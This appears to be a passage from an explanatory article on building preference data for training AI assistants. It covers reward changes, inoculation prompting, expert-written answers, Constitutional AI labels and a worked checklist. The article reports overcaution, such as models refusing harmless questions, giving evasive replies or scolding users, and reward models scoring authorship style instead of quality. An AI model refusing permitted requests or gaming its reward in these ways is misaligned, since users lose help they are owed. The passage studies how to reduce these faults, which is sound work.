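Identifying an unwanted behavior that the data teaches was easier than preventing the model from learning it. For excessive formatting, leaving the relevant tokens out of training and subtracting a score for the feature from the reward both worked well. But attempts to reduce bold type often reduced tables and emojis too, because the detectors responded to formatting in general. For refusals, filtering could only stop the model from learning the unwanted behavior. Only changing the reward fairly consistently increased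 refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which leaves the responses unchanged but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompt. The model can then learn to associate the trait with that instruction, which is absent in normal use. This suppressed traits that the researchers had planted, such as overconfidence, but did not consistently improve refusals.

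Rare behaviours were the hardest to remove. Of four that the researchers targeted, only invented links became reliably less common. Questionable fan fiction still increased after they filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found many more examples of it in the data used for the earlier imitation stage, and filtering preference pairs can't undo what a model has already learned by imitation.

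### Collecting better responses

Changing the labels won't help if both responses are poor. Anthropic addressed this with online collection, in which workers compared responses from models already trained with RLHF. To test this approach, the company trained two assistants for helpfulness with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the base-model round, and the other used the same number split evenly between the base-model, rejection-sampling and online rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

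The datasets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the result. But the result can't be attributed to the online comparisons alone, because another third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. Anthropic also thought its workers had probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more reliable. Better responses are still a plausible cause, because the base data contains few very good ones, and a reward model trained on it has little basis for scoring them once the assistant starts writing them.

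Online collection can also make the two responses in a pair too similar, because RLHF reduces the variety in a model's writing. Anthropic partly avoided this by showing workers responses from several versions of the model at once.

Anthropic also planned to ask workers to choose the best response to harmful prompts, but its early request for the least harmful response had confused workers who were trying to provoke harm. To avoid this confusion, one person could write the attack and another, with no interest in its success, could choose the best reply.

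The instructions would also have to say what "best" means. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, an assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over one trained only on helpfulness than before. Its harmlessness score also fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The workers also came from a different company, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

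### Answers written by experts

Experts can write the preferred response when no model can write a good one. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* for questions that require knowledge of Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven scholars looked for prompts that models answered badly, then wrote, edited or approved better responses. This produced 2,782 example answers and 5,386 preference pairs. The rejected responses came from models, and the researchers counted the chosen response as expert-written in 91% of the pairs.

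They added this material to the much larger training data of a 4-billion-parameter model. Three senior scholars then compared the resulting models on 150 new questions without knowing which was which:

| Comparison | Preferred the model with more expert data | Preferred the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers added | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Preference pairs added as well | 28.0% | 20.9% |

The remaining judgements were ties or cases where both answers failed. The example answers clearly helped, but the further gain from the preference pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.166). The scholars' agreement on that comparison was barely above chance, so a small real improvement would have been hard to detect. Many of the chosen responses had also been used earlier as example answers, so the model had less to learn from the pairs.

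The pairs may have added so little for another reason. When people write nearly all the chosen responses and models write all the rejected ones, a model can fit the labels by telling human writing from model writing. DPO would then push it toward the experts' vocabulary and rhythm without necessarily improving its reasoning. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and the two kinds of writing should have been harder to tell apart because the "expert" responses include lightly edited model text, and language models polished and translated the finished answers.

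Detecting authorship is easy enough to be tempting. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) tested an AI-text detector, Pangram, on pairs of passages that differed in writing quality. Pangram identified the better passage almost perfectly on some sets where a person had written it and a model had written the worse one, but it did little better than guessing on pairs without that contrast. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) uses a reward model as the detector, so reward scores can evidently carry information about authorship.

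A developer can test whether a reward model relies on style by having one model paraphrase both responses in each pair, which removes much of the difference in style. If the reward model's accuracy falls sharply, it was probably relying on style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) applied this test to its own pairs, and the reward models' preferences persisted. A harder test would pair two expert answers, one containing a deliberate mistake.

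### Labels from a language model

*Constitutional AI* also introduced AI-written harmlessness labels. Anthropic had an assistant trained only to be helpful criticise and revise its own replies to harmful prompts. A new model trained on the revisions then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, most of them model-generated. Another model judged which response in each pair was better according to one of 16 principles, picked at random. Anthropic trained a single reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

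Unlike a crowdworker's click, an AI label can give the probability that one response is better. If the judge gives response A a 70% chance of being better, training aims to score A above B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which capped the target score difference at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

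Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants, which almost never gave evasive replies, more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. But the comparison involved more than a difference between human and AI labels. The AI judged responses from a model that had already learned to revise harmful answers, while the human labels came from workers who had picked the more harmful of two often poor responses. The workers who compared the finished assistants also had instructions to mark down evasiveness.

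The AI labels also had faults. With too much training, the assistant scolded users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for", whatever they had asked. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. AI labels have the advantage that a developer can correct a badly worded rule and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

Developers now combine several kinds of label. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the company's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company still has outside workers select preferred responses. OpenAI's safe-completion training resembles marking with a rubric more than comparing pairs of responses. Nvidia relied on human judgements for HelpSteer3 in 2025.

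The choice between more human labels and AI labels depends partly on which mistakes a developer is willing to risk. More human labels can average out some individual mistakes, but a language model that misinterprets a rule does so in the same way for every pair of responses. A developer who relies on AI labels therefore needs people to check a sample, especially for prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

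### A worked checklist

Suppose a company is building an assistant for household advice. It has 10,000 prompts: 7,000 everyday questions, 1,500 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill the mould behind a shower. A model has written two responses to each. The company has set aside another 400 prompts of each kind for testing, none of them close copies of the rest. The figures below are invented.

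1. Compare the responses before paying for labels. For 80% of the harmful requests, both responses are refusals in nearly the same words, so annotators could teach the model almost nothing about refusing well. The company generates new candidates, including refusals with reasons and safe partial answers.

2. Decide what to ask. Annotators who didn't write the prompts judge helpfulness and harm separately, then choose the best response overall. They may declare a tie, and the company records who made each choice.

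3. Check how reliable the choices are. Three people judge the same 500 pairs, and each annotator repeats some pairs two weeks later. People repeat 90% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 65%. Most of the disagreement is therefore not carelessness, and the company looks for instructions that people are reading differently.

4. Calculate win rates for each kind of prompt. Refusals beat answers 90% of the time for harmful requests, which is good, but also 55% of the time for questions like the one about mould.

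5. Read the pairs before changing any labels. In a sample of 100 alarming but harmless questions where a refusal won, 60 annotators had misjudged the question. In the other 40 pairs, the losing answer was dangerous, for example because it recommended mixing bleach with vinegar. Flipping all 100 labels would have rewarded that advice, so the company asks a second annotator to judge every such pair again.

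6. Balance features that win for the wrong reason. In 2,000 pairs, only one response uses a list, and it wins 1,360 of them. After reading a sample, the company decides that most of this advantage comes from appearance. It adds 720 pairs in which the list contains worse advice and loses, which brings the record to 1,360 wins and 1,360 losses.

7. Look for signs of authorship. Experts wrote 500 of the chosen responses, and a trial reward model prefers them to the models' responses 95% of the time. After another model paraphrases both sides, the figure falls to 70%. The company adds the paraphrased pairs to the training data and asks the experts to write some of the losing answers too.

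8. Test the repairs on the prompts set aside at the start. The company trains one reward model on the original data and another on the repaired data, with the same settings:

| Test prompts | Response that should win | Original data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | The better advice | 74% | 75% |
| Harmless but alarming questions | A sound answer | 58% | 76% |
| Harmful requests | A refusal with a reason | 91% | 84% |

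With 400 prompts of each kind, the one-point gain on everyday questions could easily be chance, but the 18-point gain and the 7-point loss probably aren't. The repairs have made the reward model much better at recognising harmless questions and somewhat worse at rewarding refusals of harmful ones, so the company reviews the pairs it judged again in step 5 and adds more comparisons for harmful requests. Once both results are acceptable, the company trains the assistant and tests it on the same prompts, counting how often the assistant refuses the question about mould and how often it answers a request it should have refused.
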